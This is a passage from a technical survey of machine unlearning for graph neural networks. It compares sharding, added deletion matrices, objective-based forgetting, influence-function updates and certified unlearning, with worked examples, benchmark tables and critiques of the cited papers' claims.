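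Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Entropy based Partitioning for Spatiotemporal Graph Unlearning*, keep the shards but add connections between them. Their method, IsleNet, is for forecasting on networks such as traffic sensors. The operator splits the network into a few regions, checks that none covers only a small part of it, and trains one model per region. With those models frozen, the operator trains a small extra network, the "virtual edges", that passes information between the most central sensors of different regions. After a deletion, the operator retrains the affected regions and then retrains the virtual edges from scratch, because they were trained on data from all regions.

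On 170 traffic sensors in California, IsleNet's forecasting error was 6% higher than that of a model trained on the whole network. Without the virtual edges, it was 23% higher. After 17 sensors were deleted, the gap between IsleNet and a retrained model was 2.4%.

The reported time savings are harder to accept. Guo and colleagues write that deleting the 17 sensors took about 60 seconds with an ordinary model and 5 seconds with IsleNet's four regions, because only the affected regions need retraining. But 17 random deletions would affect 3.97 of the 4 regions on average, so IsleNet could skip almost no retraining. The original training took 600 seconds for the ordinary model and 360 for IsleNet, so both retraining runs must have been much shorter than training from scratch. Their algorithm specifies new starting weights for the virtual edges but not for the regional models. If the regional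 models started from their old weights, they would still contain what they had learned from the deleted sensors.

### What exactness covers

SISA is exact because its split is random. Removing Ana's record leaves a random split of everyone else, just as if she had never taken part. GraphEraser's split, however, depends on the data. It may have put Ben in Ana's shard because they are friends, and he stays there after her record is removed, although a system built without her might have put him in another shard. With BEKM, her features also influenced which shards her neighbours were assigned to.

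For this reason, Min Chen and colleagues call GraphEraser approximate, and Wang and colleagues say the same of GUIDE. But Jain and colleagues credit both with a guarantee, and Li and colleagues call such methods "deterministic". They disagree about what to compare the result with. Guo and colleagues call a deletion exact if the result cannot be told apart from retraining "under the same partition and training protocol". Given the partition, retraining a shard without Ana removes her from that shard's model, but the guarantee doesn't cover the partition itself.

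Some of the other parts also leak information about deleted nodes. GraphEraser relearns the weights $w_i$ only if the deleted node was among those used to learn them. But the weights were also fitted to the predictions of the old shard models, one of which was trained on the deleted node. Relearning the weights after every deletion would prevent this leak. Min Chen and colleagues measured the relearning time at 1.3 seconds on Cora and 33 seconds on Physics.

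GUIDE leaks information about deleted nodes through neighbour counts. Wang and colleagues record each node's number of neighbours before the split and don't revise it when other shards change. If Ben's friend Cleo, who is in another shard, deletes her account, Ben keeps the invented friend that replaced her in his shard, and that shard's model still reflects that he once had two friends.

Min Chen and colleagues argue that keeping the partition is lawful. They cite Article 7 of the GDPR, under which withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, and compare the partition to a search engine's index, from which a company removes an entry without recomputing the ranking. Article 7 settles whether the company was allowed to compute the partition, but it doesn't obviously settle whether the company may keep using it, which is a question for Article 17. A fixed partition seems to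 leak little, since membership inference worked hardly better against it than against a new one. An operator who wants to remove this leak can periodically split the graph again and retrain all the shards, which means repeating the work of the initial setup.

### Requests that depend on earlier outputs

Even SISA's guarantee holds only if people choose what to delete without regard to the model. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that this is often false. For example, security researchers might publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, and those people would then ask for deletion.

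Gupta and colleagues define a guarantee that covers such cases. It resembles certified unlearning, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but it has to hold after every request, except for sequences of requests that occur with a total probability of at most $\gamma$. It limits how much more likely a result may be after unlearning than after retraining, but not the reverse, because there is no harm in an observer becoming more convinced that the operator retrained. SISA satisfies the definition with $\alpha = \beta = \gamma = 0$ when the requests don't depend on the published models, and fails it when they do.

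Retraining only the affected shards can give a different result from full retraining when deletion requests depend on the published predictions. In an extreme case, suppose those predictions reveal who is in shard 1, perhaps because one of the models is unusually confident about those people, and all of them ask to leave. Shard 1 is now empty. If 1,000 people remain, a new random split into 20 shards would almost never leave one empty, so full retraining would almost never produce the updated system. The operator made the original split at random, but the deletion requests depended on it. Gupta and colleagues built a practical attack along these lines against SISA on three image datasets.

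Their remedy is to hide the split by adding random noise to the published predictions. If the predictions then reveal little about which record went to which shard, a guarantee for independent deletion requests also holds for dependent ones. The noise has to protect only the random choices made in training, not the records. In their experiments, less noise than the theorem requires was enough to defeat the attack.

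GraphEraser has the same weakness, as Min Chen and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker might exploit it even more easily on a graph, since the shards roughly follow communities and anyone who can see the friendships can guess at the shards.

Hiding the split may not be enough either. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves that a method can satisfy the definition for dependent requests and still expose deleted records in the models released afterwards. The proof uses a specially constructed method, so it doesn't show that SISA leaks in this way. The paper proposes differential privacy for the records themselves as a remedy, but this sharply reduces the accuracy of GNNs.

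## Training a model to forget with extra layers or new objectives

An operator who did not set up shards before training can still avoid full retraining by briefly training the model further, with an objective that rewards forgetting the deleted records and leaving everything else unchanged. These aims conflict because the deleted records and their neighbours share weights and messages.

### GNNDelete's added matrices

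Cheng, Dasoulas and colleagues (2023), in *GNNDelete*, call each matrix that they add after a frozen layer a deletion operator, but "deletion matrix" avoids confusion with the person running the model. To delete the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, the matrix $W_D^l$ after layer $l$ changes the representation $h_w$ of some nodes only:

$$h'_w = \begin{cases}\phi(h_w;\,W_D^l) & \text{if } w \in S^l_{uv}\\ h_w & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

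Here $\phi$ multiplies its input by the matrix and applies a nonlinear function, and $S^l_{uv}$ contains the nodes within $l$ steps of either endpoint of the edge. The first layer's matrix therefore changes the representations of the two endpoints and their direct neighbours, and the second layer's matrix reaches one step further. To delete a node, the operator deletes all its edges in this way.

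All affected nodes share one matrix per layer, so the number of trained values does not depend on the graph. With layers that output 64 and 32 numbers per node, the operator trains $64^2 + 32^2 = 5{,}120$ values.

Two losses guide the training. Deleted edge consistency makes the endpoints look like two randomly chosen nodes $p$ and $q$, and neighbourhood influence keeps the surrounding nodes as they were:

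$$L^l_{DEC} = \mathrm{MSE}\left([h'_u;h'_v],\,[h_p;h_q]\right), \qquad L^l_{NI} = \mathrm{MSE}\left(\{h'_w\},\,\{h_w\}\right)_{w\in S^l_{uv}}$$

$$L^l = \lambda L^l_{DEC} + (1-\lambda)L^l_{NI}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, the semicolon joins two representations end to end, and the values without a prime come from the original model on the original graph. Each layer's loss updates only that layer's matrix.

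### One deleted friendship

Suppose Ana and Ben delete their friendship, and the operator adds a matrix after only the last layer. Cheng and colleagues also tested this variant. The original outputs were 3.93 for Ana, 3.87 for Ben, 2.65 for Cleo and 1.43 for Dan.

If the random pair is Cleo and Dan, the first loss pulls Ana towards 2.65 and Ben towards 1.43. Because the pair changes at every step, the first loss on average pulls both endpoints, Ana and Ben, towards the mean of all four people, 2.97. The second loss, read literally, also covers the endpoints, and pulls Ana back towards 3.93 and Ben back towards 3.87. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the first loss counts double for the endpoints, since it averages over two people and the second over four. If the matrix could move each person freely, Ana and Ben would both end up near 3.3.

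But running the network on the graph without the friendship, with all weights still at 1, gives 6.00 for Ana and 2.27 for Ben. Neither loss uses those values as targets, because one uses a stranger's representation and the other uses a representation computed while the friendship existed.

Using the same matrix for every affected node is a further constraint. With one number per person, the matrix is a single multiplier (ignoring the nonlinear function), so lowering Ana from 6.00 to 3.3 also lowers Ben from 2.27 to about 1.25. Real representations contain dozens of numbers, so the matrix can adjust nodes more independently, but it still has to work for all of them.

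### What the balance between the losses does

Cheng and colleagues tested GNNDelete on seven graphs, from citation networks to a biomedical knowledge graph with five million edges. They deleted between 0.5% and 5% of the edges, or at most 2.5% on the largest graphs, and mostly measured how well the models predicted missing links. The table shows the results for a GCN on DBLP, a citation network, when they deleted 2.5% of the edges and varied $\lambda$.

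| | AUC on test edges | AUC for telling kept edges from deleted ones |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.964 | 0.506 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.964 | 0.492 |
| $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.961 | 0.593 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.934 | 0.748 |
| $\lambda = 0.8$ | 0.893 | 0.759 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.858 | 0.757 |

The GNNDelete paper treats a higher score in the last column as better, chooses $\lambda = 0.5$ because it gives the best average of the two columns, and reports that GNNDelete outperforms retraining. This is hard to accept if the retrained model is the standard. The retrained model cannot distinguish deleted edges from kept ones, because a deleted friendship was real and still looks plausible. With a score of 0.748, GNNDelete gives deleted edges noticeably lower probabilities than kept ones, so someone who studies its outputs might be able to guess which links people asked to remove. The row closest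 to retraining is $\lambda = 0$, where no part of the objective encourages forgetting.

After Cheng and colleagues deleted 100 nodes from DBLP, GNNDelete classified 79.3% of nodes correctly, compared with 84.5% for the retrained model and 71.8% for GraphEraser. In later benchmarks, GNNDelete lost much more accuracy.

On WordNet18, a graph of relations between words, GNNDelete ran 12.3 times faster than retraining. The abstract also gives a 9.3-fold saving in space over retraining, but the body of the paper gives the same figure for a comparison with GraphEraser. The paper measures space by the number of trainable parameters. On one collaboration network, GNNDelete trains 5,120 parameters and full retraining trains 5,216, but GNNDelete still needs the frozen weights to make predictions.

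Cheng and colleagues also prove a bound on how the score of a deleted edge can change:

$$\langle z_u,z_v\rangle - \langle z'_u,z'_v\rangle \;\ge\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\lVert W_D\rVert^2\right)\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert^2$$

The products on the left are the edge's scores before and after unlearning. The paper concludes that the new prediction cannot differ much from the old one, but the inequality only limits how far the score can rise, and a forgetting method is supposed to lower it. The inequality also compares the new model with the original rather than with the retrained one, so it doesn't certify a deletion.

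### Over-forgetting

Tan and colleagues call it over-forgetting when a model does much worse on the remaining data than a retrained model would. They measure it as the average gap between the two models' predicted probabilities for the kept edges.

They attribute this to the random pairs. Friends usually resemble each other, and they still do after their friendship is deleted from the data. Training the model to treat them as strangers adds noise, which message passing spreads to their neighbours. The second loss can't fully correct this because its targets come from the graph before the edge was deleted.

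Their experiments support the diagnosis. With 5% of the edges deleted, GNNDelete scored 0.934 on PubMed with a GCN, compared with 0.970 for retraining. Dropping the deleted-edge loss and keeping the neighbourhood loss raised the score to 0.968. This variant also came closer to retraining than full GNNDelete did in the other eleven combinations of dataset and architecture. These results agree with the $\lambda = 0$ row above and with the results of Unlink to Unlearn, which also show that the forgetting loss mainly does harm for random edge deletions.

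Gradient ascent, an older and simpler technique, trains the model to increase its error on the deleted records. It over-forgets far more, lowering the score in the same PubMed test to 0.375, which is worse than guessing.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization*, explain the collapse by the strength of the push, which does not ease off as the model forgets. They borrow a loss from work on language models that multiplies the push by

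$$\frac{2\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta}+\pi_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

where $\pi$ is the current predicted probability of a deleted edge, $\pi_{ref}$ is its probability under the original model and $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the probability is a tenth of what it was.

On graphs this was not enough, because the probabilities of the kept edges fell along with those of the deleted ones. So Chen and colleagues also weaken the messages along kept edges, which makes the deleted edges relatively more influential, and add two terms that preserve the rest of the model. Their method, INPO, is gentler than gradient ascent but still drives the deleted edges' probabilities as low as possible, which retraining does not do.

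### MEGU: predicting and forgetting together

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Effective and General Graph Unlearning via Mutual Evolution* that GNNDelete gets slower as a network gets deeper and that the operator cannot continue training the model afterwards. Their method, MEGU, changes the GNN's own weights.

The operator first looks for the neighbours that the deletion affects most. It averages features over the graph twice, once with the real features and once with the deleted nodes' features inverted, so that $x$ becomes $1-x$. In a citation network, inversion swaps the words a paper contains for the words it lacks. The operator selects the neighbours whose two averages differ most as the strongly influenced ones, starting with a strict threshold and loosening it by 0.1 at a time until a step adds no more nodes.

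The operator then trains a working copy of the GNN together with one linear layer on top of it, while a frozen copy of the original model supplies the targets:

$$L_p = \sum_{w\in N}\left[\mathrm{CE}(p_w,\bar p_w)+\mathrm{KL}(q_w,p_w)\right], \qquad L_u = \sum_{u\in D}\left[-\mathrm{CE}(q_u,\bar p_u)+\mathrm{KL}(p_u,q_u)\right]$$

$$L = L_p+\kappa L_u$$

$N$ is the set of strongly influenced neighbours and $D$ the set of deleted nodes. For each node, $p$ is the working GNN's prediction, $q$ the linear layer's and $\bar p$ the frozen model's. CE (cross-entropy) and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measure how far apart two predictions are. The first loss keeps the neighbours' predictions close to their old ones and brings the GNN and the linear layer into agreement. The second pushes the linear layer away from the old predictions for the deleted nodes, while its KL term keeps the layer's predictions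 from moving too far from the GNN's. Finally, MEGU smooths its predictions along the remaining edges.

Li and colleagues deleted 10% of the training nodes from several graphs. The table gives their F1 scores (%) and times for a GCN.

| | Retraining | GNNDelete | MEGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.6 (14.5 s) | 81.7 (1.1 s) | 85.2 (0.2 s) |
| Computers (products bought together) | 83.1 (62.7 s) | 83.4 (1.3 s) | 85.6 (0.2 s) |
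| Physics | 95.2 (169.1 s) | 93.0 (1.8 s) | 95.9 (0.6 s) |

MEGU is more accurate than retraining on two of these three graphs. Li and colleagues credit the joint training, which they think compensates for the lost data. The final smoothing could also explain the gain, since it could improve any model's predictions and was not applied to the retrained model. The training targets also come from the old model, which learned from the deleted nodes, so some of the extra accuracy could come from information that the request was meant to remove.

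### AGU: a different objective for each kind of deletion

MEGU treats an edge deletion as if both endpoints were deleted nodes. *Adaptive Graph Unlearning* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the model forget too much. If Ana and Ben end their friendship, the model should keep using their cycling hours, but MEGU's second loss pushes it away from its old predictions for both.

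They make the opposite complaint about node deletions. Once Ana has left the graph, she has no edges, so methods that penalise the model for predicting her old label use only her own features. These methods therefore don't train the model to forget that she was connected to Ben.

The AGU method has separate losses for edges and features. The edge loss resembles GNNDelete's, but the comparison pair comes from nodes near both endpoints instead of from the whole graph, so that the endpoints can remain similar after their edge is deleted. For features, the operator runs the old model on each affected node without any edges, which shows what the node's own features predict, and trains the new model to predict something different. This preserves the information the node legitimately receives from its neighbours. A node deletion uses both losses, with the edge loss multiplied by 0.1.

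AGU also corrects the set of affected neighbours. In a GCN, a deletion travels one extra step, as from Ana to Dan, but this doesn't happen in a graph attention network (GAT), which doesn't normalise by neighbour counts. Ding and colleagues found that most earlier methods used the same range for every architecture. To find the affected nodes without analysing the architecture, they run an untrained network of the same type on the graph before and after the deletion, with all randomness switched off, and note which nodes' outputs differ.

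In tests that deleted 5% of nodes, edges or features from up to seven graphs, AGU's F1 score averaged 1.37% higher than the best competitor's for nodes, 1.21% for edges and 1.26% for features. On Flickr, a graph of 89,250 images, AGU took 0.31 seconds to make a GCN forget the deleted nodes, compared with 1.82 for MEGU, 8.32 for GNNDelete and 172 for retraining. Only ETR was faster, at 0.22 seconds, but it first has to extract a subgraph for each request.

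These gains are small, and they are in accuracy rather than closeness to retraining. On the Computers graph, AGU scored 86.3 with a GCN, while the retrained model scored 83.7, so the doubt about MEGU's scores applies here too. When Ding and colleagues removed AGU's components one at a time, including the specialised edge and feature losses, the score fell by at most about 2.4 points. The reasoning behind their argument about forgetting too much or too little is therefore more convincing than the measured effect.

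### Added matrices or changed weights

GNNDelete's main advantage is that it doesn't change predictions for nodes far from the deletion, whereas changing the model's weights can affect every prediction. This advantage nearly disappears on dense graphs. Ding and colleagues report that deleting 1% of the nodes from the Photo and Computers graphs affects over 70% of the remaining nodes in a two-layer GNN.

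The number of added matrices grows with the number of layers, not the number of requests, because the operator keeps training the same matrices for each new request. However, the list of nodes to which the matrices apply grows as requests accumulate. This list may be the extra storage criticized in *GraphGuard*, and keeping it after an erasure request is awkward because it records roughly where the deletions took place. The matrices also have limited capacity. When Cheng and colleagues deleted edges from DBLP in five batches of 0.5%, the AUC for distinguishing kept edges from deleted ones (higher is better) fell from 0.829 to 0.748.

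Training the frozen layers again on new data changes their outputs, so the matrices no longer fit those outputs. MEGU and AGU avoid this problem because AGU leaves an ordinary GNN and MEGU leaves a GNN with one extra layer on top.

### How many neighbours to repair

Repairing too few neighbours leaves damage from the deletion, while repairing too many wastes time and ties more of the model to its old outputs. Ding and colleagues recommend running the trained model on the graph before and after the deletion, ranking the affected nodes by how much their representations change, and repairing the top 40% or so. Adding their selection rules to GNNDelete raised its F1 score with a GCN from 83.9 to 85.2 and cut its time from 1.96 to 1.62 seconds when 1% of the nodes were deleted from the Computers dataset.

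### When to stop

GNNDelete's forgetting loss has a minimum, so training can run until it converges, which took over 200 passes through the data in tests by Li and colleagues. Gradient ascent, MEGU and AGU use a loss that rewards distance from the old prediction. This loss has no minimum, because the model can always become more wrong, so their results depend on stopping early or on a strong enough opposing term in the loss. AGU needs 20 to 30 passes and MEGU 30 to 50, although the MEGU paper's appendix sets 100.

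Over-forgetting lowers accuracy or probabilities on the kept data, which the operator can monitor. Forgetting too little is harder to notice. Feeding a deleted node back in to see whether the model still predicts its label is not a reliable test, because a model that never saw the node would also predict the label correctly if the node is typical of its group.

Ding, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Re-understanding Graph Unlearning through Memorization*, make this distinction precise. They score how strongly a model memorised node $i$ by how much more often it predicts the label $y_i$ when the node was in the training data:

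$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{\text{trained with } i}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right] - \Pr_{\text{trained without } i}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

Their full score adds the effect on the node's neighbours. They then deleted the least and the most memorised tenth of Cora's training nodes from a GCN. Every method they tested nearly matched retraining when the least memorised nodes were deleted, but did over 40% worse on the most memorised ones, whose labels the models kept predicting. Highly memorised nodes tend to have few neighbours and lie at the edges of the graph. Unlearning is usually tested on random deletions, which rarely include these nodes, but real requests may well concern unusual people or mislabelled records.

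A single weight between forgetting and preserving is therefore unlikely to suit every request, and it does not carry over between graphs. Li and colleagues' best values of $\kappa$ range from 0.01 to 0.1, and the two settings of their smoothing step range from 0.02 to 0.94. They also found that a larger $\kappa$ removes the effect of false edges more thoroughly but makes predictions on the remaining nodes worse or less stable. An operator cannot tune these settings against a retrained model for every request, because that would mean retraining each time. A workable compromise is to retrain once for a trial deletion that resembles the expected requests, including some poorly connected nodes, and choose the settings that bring the unlearned model closest to the retrained one.

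## Calculating the weight change with influence functions, and certifying it

Further training moves a model towards its target in many small steps. A single calculated step can replace them if the operator knows how the training error curves around the trained weights. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that bring the weights close to those of the retrained model from methods that only make the outputs similar. The calculated step is of the first kind, which makes it possible to prove how close the resulting weights are to the retrained ones.

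### One Newton step

Training looks for the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest total error. At that point the gradients of the individual records' errors, which are the directions in which each record pulls the weights, cancel out:

$$\sum_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*) = 0$$

If the operator deletes record $z$, the remaining gradients sum to $-\nabla\ell_z(\theta^*)$ instead of zero. To find the new minimum, Newton's method divides this leftover slope by the curvature of the error. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian, $H$:

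$$\theta' = \theta^* + H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta^*)$$

For example, a model with one weight can be fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by minimizing the sum of half the squared distances. The best weight is the mean, 5, where the three gradients are 3, 1 and −4. Deleting the 9 leaves a total gradient of 4. Each remaining number contributes 1 to the curvature, for a total of 2, so the step gives $5 - 4/2 = 3$. This is exactly the mean of 2 and 4, because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. For the same reason, Chien and colleagues get exact unlearning from a single step when they fit a linear model by least squares.

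The usual influence function divides by the curvature of all three numbers and gives $5 - 4/3 \approx 3.67$. Its derivation takes the rate at which the optimum moves when one record counts slightly less and extends it to complete removal, ignoring the fact that deleting the record also removes its curvature. For a mean, deleting $k$ of $n$ records this way covers $(n-k)/n$ of the distance to the right answer. That is two thirds here, but 95% when the operator deletes 5% of a dataset.

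### What a graph adds

The ordinary influence function ignores how deleting a node changes its neighbours' errors. For an unlabelled node such as Ana, there is therefore nothing to subtract, and the formula does not change the weights.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GIF*, correct the formula by including every node whose output the deletion changes. Their Graph Influence Function (GIF) adds up the gradients of these nodes on the old graph, subtracts their gradients on the new graph, and multiplies the difference by $H^{-1}$:

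$$\Delta\theta = H^{-1}\left[\sum_{i \in D \cup N}\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*; G) - \sum_{i \in N}\nabla \ell_i(\theta^*; G')\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of deleted nodes, $N$ is the set of affected nodes, $G$ is the old graph and $G'$ is the new one. In a network with $k$ layers, $N$ reaches $k$ steps from a node with deleted features or from either end of a deleted edge, and $k+1$ steps from a deleted node.

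In the example of the four friends, suppose a model multiplies each person's value after two rounds of averaging by one weight $w$. The operator fits $w$ by least squares so that Ben's score comes close to 1 (he would join the club) and Dan's to 0. With Ana in the graph, Ben's and Dan's values are 3.87 and 1.43, and the best weight is 0.227. Without her, the values are 2.27 and 1.52, and the best weight rises to 0.304.

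| Method | Weight after deleting Ana |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 0.227 |
| GIF, with the old graph's curvature | 0.261 |
| Newton step, with the new graph's curvature | 0.304 |
| Retraining | 0.304 |

GIF covers less than half the distance because deleting Ana removes more than half of the curvature. On a graph with thousands of labelled nodes, one deletion changes the curvature far less.

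### Avoiding the full matrix

A model with $p$ weights has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. *Certified Edge Unlearning for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Shen and colleagues) reports that storing it would take about 50 GB for a GNN on the CS co-author network. But the operator only needs the product of $H^{-1}$ with one vector $v$ (the bracket in the formula above), and standard software can multiply $H$ by a vector without building $H$.

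GIF uses this in a loop that starts at $x_0 = v$ and repeats

$$x_t = v + x_{t-1} - \frac{1}{s}H x_{t-1}$$

until $x$ settles, after which $x/s$ is the answer. The scaling number $s$ has to be large enough for the loop to converge. In the example with the three numbers, $v$ is −4 and the full curvature is 3. With $s = 1$, the values grow without limit. With $s = 4$, they run −4, −5, −5.25, −5.31 and approach −5.33, and dividing by 4 gives −1.33, the step from 5 to 3.67.

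The formula printed in the GIF paper multiplies by the scaling number $s$, but Wu, Yang and colleagues recommend large values, 1,000 for a GCN and over 16,000 for a GAT on Cora. Those values make sense only if the formula divides by $s$, as the one here does. GIF runs the loop 100 times, which makes only about 10% of the required change in any direction where the curvature is a thousandth of $s$. With a large $s$, the edited model can therefore stay close to the old one and keep its accuracy, which is easy to mistake for success even though it has forgotten little. Wu, Yang and colleagues are aware that a method can look good by suppressing the weight change, so they also tested whether GIF undoes the damage from false edges. It did so better than the ordinary influence function.

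To unlearn 5% of Cora's edges from a GCN, GIF took 0.16 seconds, compared with 6.33 seconds for retraining. The F1 scores were 0.822 for GIF and 0.821 for retraining. On CS, the times were 0.26 and 55.95 seconds. GIF was less accurate than retraining on Citeseer, with an F1 score of 0.693 compared with 0.732.

Wu, Shen and colleagues instead use conjugate gradient, a standard method for minimising $\tfrac12 x^\top Hx - v^\top x$. The minimum is at $x = H^{-1}v$, and the operator can stop once the gradient of this expression is small enough.

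### ETR: scaling down the weights that matter most to the deleted data

*Erase Then Rectify* (Yang, Han and colleagues) avoids the inverse Hessian. Its method, ETR, scores each weight's importance to a group of records by the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities, a diagonal approximation of the Fisher information matrix. The operator computes these scores for all the data, for the deleted records and for their neighbours.

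In the erase stage, the operator shrinks the weights that matter much more to the deleted records than to the data as a whole. If the cutoff for the ratio of these two importances is 2 and a weight's ratio is 4, the operator halves the weight. A similar rule uses the product of the deleted records' and the neighbours' ratios to find weights through which message passing spread the deleted data. The cutoffs adjust to each dataset so that each rule selects a fixed share of the weights. Shares of 0.8% to 1.6% gave the best results.

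The rectify stage repairs the damage with one step of gradient descent. Computing the gradient on all the remaining data would be slow, so the operator starts from the gradient saved at the end of training and subtracts the deleted records' share. The operator then recomputes the neighbours' share on the edited model and leaves the other records' share unchanged. Yang and colleagues call ETR training-free, which is accurate if a single gradient step does not count as training.

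They deleted 5% of the nodes from several graphs and compared F1 scores (%) and times for a GCN:

| | Retraining | GIF | ETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.4 (7.5 s) | 75.9 (0.2 s) | 83.5 (0.02 s) |
| Physics | 95.9 (857 s) | 91.4 (3.3 s) | 95.7 (0.07 s) |
| ogbn-arxiv (citations) | 67.5 (152 s) | 62.1 (7 s) | 66.4 (0.08 s) |
| ogbn-products (products bought together) | 73.6 (519 s) | out of memory | 73.8 (0.5 s) |

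GIF did much better with a GAT, and on Cora it beat ETR, 81.7 to 79.7. On the largest graph, ETR needed 1.2 GB of memory, compared with 11.2 GB for retraining.

Yang and colleagues also measured the distance between the edited and retrained weights. ETR was closest in most cases, with a root-mean-square distance of 0.0009 on Cora against 0.02 for GIF. They did not report the distance for the unedited model, which may have been nearly as close, because ETR changes at most about 3% of the weights at the recommended settings and then takes one step. They prove an upper limit on the distance, but the proof treats the Fisher matrix as diagonal, and the limit is not a certificate.

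### What a certificate promises

Write $A$ for the training procedure, $U$ for the unlearning procedure, and $G$ and $G'$ for the data before and after deletion. In symbols, $U$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if every set $T$ of possible weights satisfies

$$\Pr[U(A(G)) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(G') \in T] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped.

Without randomness, no approximate method can meet this definition. If retraining always gives 3 and the unlearning step always gives 3.67, anyone can tell them apart.

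A classifier trained with logistic regression has this problem because its curvature changes with the weights. Suppose four people are asked whether they would join the cycling club, and three say yes and one says no. The model has one weight, the log-odds of a yes, and training sets it to $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$. If a person who said yes leaves, retraining gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The Newton step gives 0.654, where the gradient of the loss on the remaining records is −0.026 instead of zero. Someone who has those three records can compute this gradient and see that the operator did not retrain.

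Chien and colleagues hide the residual with a technique that Guo and colleagues developed in 2020 for data without links. During training, the operator adds a random term $b^\top\theta$ to the total error, where each entry of $b$ has standard deviation $\alpha$. The gradient of the real error at the optimum is then $-b$ instead of zero. After the Newton step it is $-b$ plus the residual, and an observer who doesn't know $b$ sees random numbers in both cases. The certificate therefore compares the edited model with one retrained with the same kind of noise. It holds if the size of the residual is at most

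$$\frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}}$$

This is the budget, which comes to 0.0228 with the usual settings in Chien and colleagues' experiments ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$).

### Spending the budget

Measuring the residual directly would cost one gradient over the remaining data, but the theorem needs a limit that does not depend on the noise. Chien and colleagues derive one from the size of the weight change and its effect on the predictions:

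$$\gamma_2\,\lVert Z'\rVert\,\lVert H^{-1}\Delta\rVert\,\lVert Z'H^{-1}\Delta\rVert$$

$Z'$ holds the remaining labelled nodes' features after averaging over the new graph, $\Delta$ is the change in the gradient, and $\gamma_2$ bounds how quickly the curvature can change (1/4 for logistic regression). For the four people, the formula gives 0.148, nearly six times the true residual.

The operator adds up these limits over successive requests. When the next request would push the total over the budget, the operator retrains from scratch with new noise and resets the total to zero. In the example, the first request exceeds the budget. Larger datasets allow more requests because each record affects the weights less.

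The operator can also prove a limit before seeing any request. The table below gives Chien and colleagues' worst-case limits for logistic regression, where $m$ is the number of labelled nodes, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, $K$ is the number of averaging steps and $d$ is the node's number of neighbours plus one. The last column uses Cora's 140 labels, $\lambda = 0.01$, $K = 2$ and a node with four neighbours.

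| Deletion | Worst-case limit on the residual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A node's features and label | $\dfrac{(2\lambda + (\frac14+\lambda)d)^2}{4\lambda^4(m-1)}$ | 313,000 |
| An edge | $\dfrac{4K^2(\frac14+\lambda)^2}{\lambda^4 m}$ | 773,000 |
| A whole node | $\dfrac{(2\lambda + K(\frac14+\lambda)(2d-1))^2}{4\lambda^4(m-1)}$ | 3,970,000 |

These numbers are far too large to be useful with a budget of 0.0228. Even a request to unlearn one node's features would fit the budget only if the graph had about 1.9 billion labelled nodes. The main cause is the division by $\lambda^4$, which multiplies the limit by 100 million when $\lambda = 0.01$.

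The formulas show that people with more connections are harder to delete, and in Chien and colleagues' experiments the residual did grow with the number of neighbours. An operator who relies on the worst-case limits and never retrains would have to refuse requests from the best-connected users, which a right to erasure does not allow.

### CGU: nodes, edges and features on linear models

Chien and colleagues' method, CGU, covers all three kinds of deletion on SGC and some related linear models. It takes the exact Newton step, using the curvature of the remaining data. The proofs use a plain average over each node and its neighbours, because other normalisations give looser bounds.

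When 20% of Cora's nodes were removed one after another, CGU was four times faster than retraining after every request, and accuracy fell by 0.1%. But CGU handles requests one at a time, so if the operator may collect them, by the fifth request CGU has used more time than retraining once for the whole batch. Chien and colleagues say their approach could be extended to batches but leave the details to other work.

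At $\varepsilon = 1$, CGU's accuracy stayed close to retraining's. According to the CGU paper, GNNs trained with differential privacy need $\varepsilon$ of at least 5 for reasonable accuracy, although those results come from other datasets.

### CEU: batches of edges

CEU, from Wu, Shen and colleagues, removes many edges in one step. It adds noise to the training error as CGU does, but uses the curvature of the full data and estimates the weight change by conjugate gradient. On an SGC trained on Cora, it was at least 100 times faster than CGU at deleting 200 to 1,000 edges.

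The proof requires a strictly convex error, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere. Wu, Shen and colleagues name SGC and graph linear networks as models that qualify. They also ran CEU on GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN with two to four layers, which do not qualify, so on these networks CEU works as an ordinary influence method without a certificate.

For a one-layer linear GCN, CEU was 11.4 times faster than retraining on Cora, 6.4 times on Citeseer and 16.2 times on CS. On CS, CEU matched the accuracy of a model retrained with noise, 0.91 in most cases, while retraining without noise gave 0.93. The noise therefore lowered accuracy by about two percentage points even before any deletion. On the deeper GCNs, CEU was up to 5.2 times faster than retraining, and its accuracy was within 1.4 points of the retrained model's. The deletions hardly changed the retrained model's accuracy, so this similarity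 is weak evidence of forgetting. Link inference performed about as poorly against CEU as against retraining.

Wu, Shen and colleagues report a result that contradicts their own theorem. Accuracy on CS fell from 0.925 to 0.9 as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 10, which they explain by saying that a larger $\varepsilon$ means more noise. But the theorem divides the noise by $\varepsilon$, so a larger $\varepsilon$ should mean less noise and higher accuracy, as Chien and colleagues found. That experiment is therefore not a sound basis for choosing $\varepsilon$.

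### IDEA: noise on the finished weights

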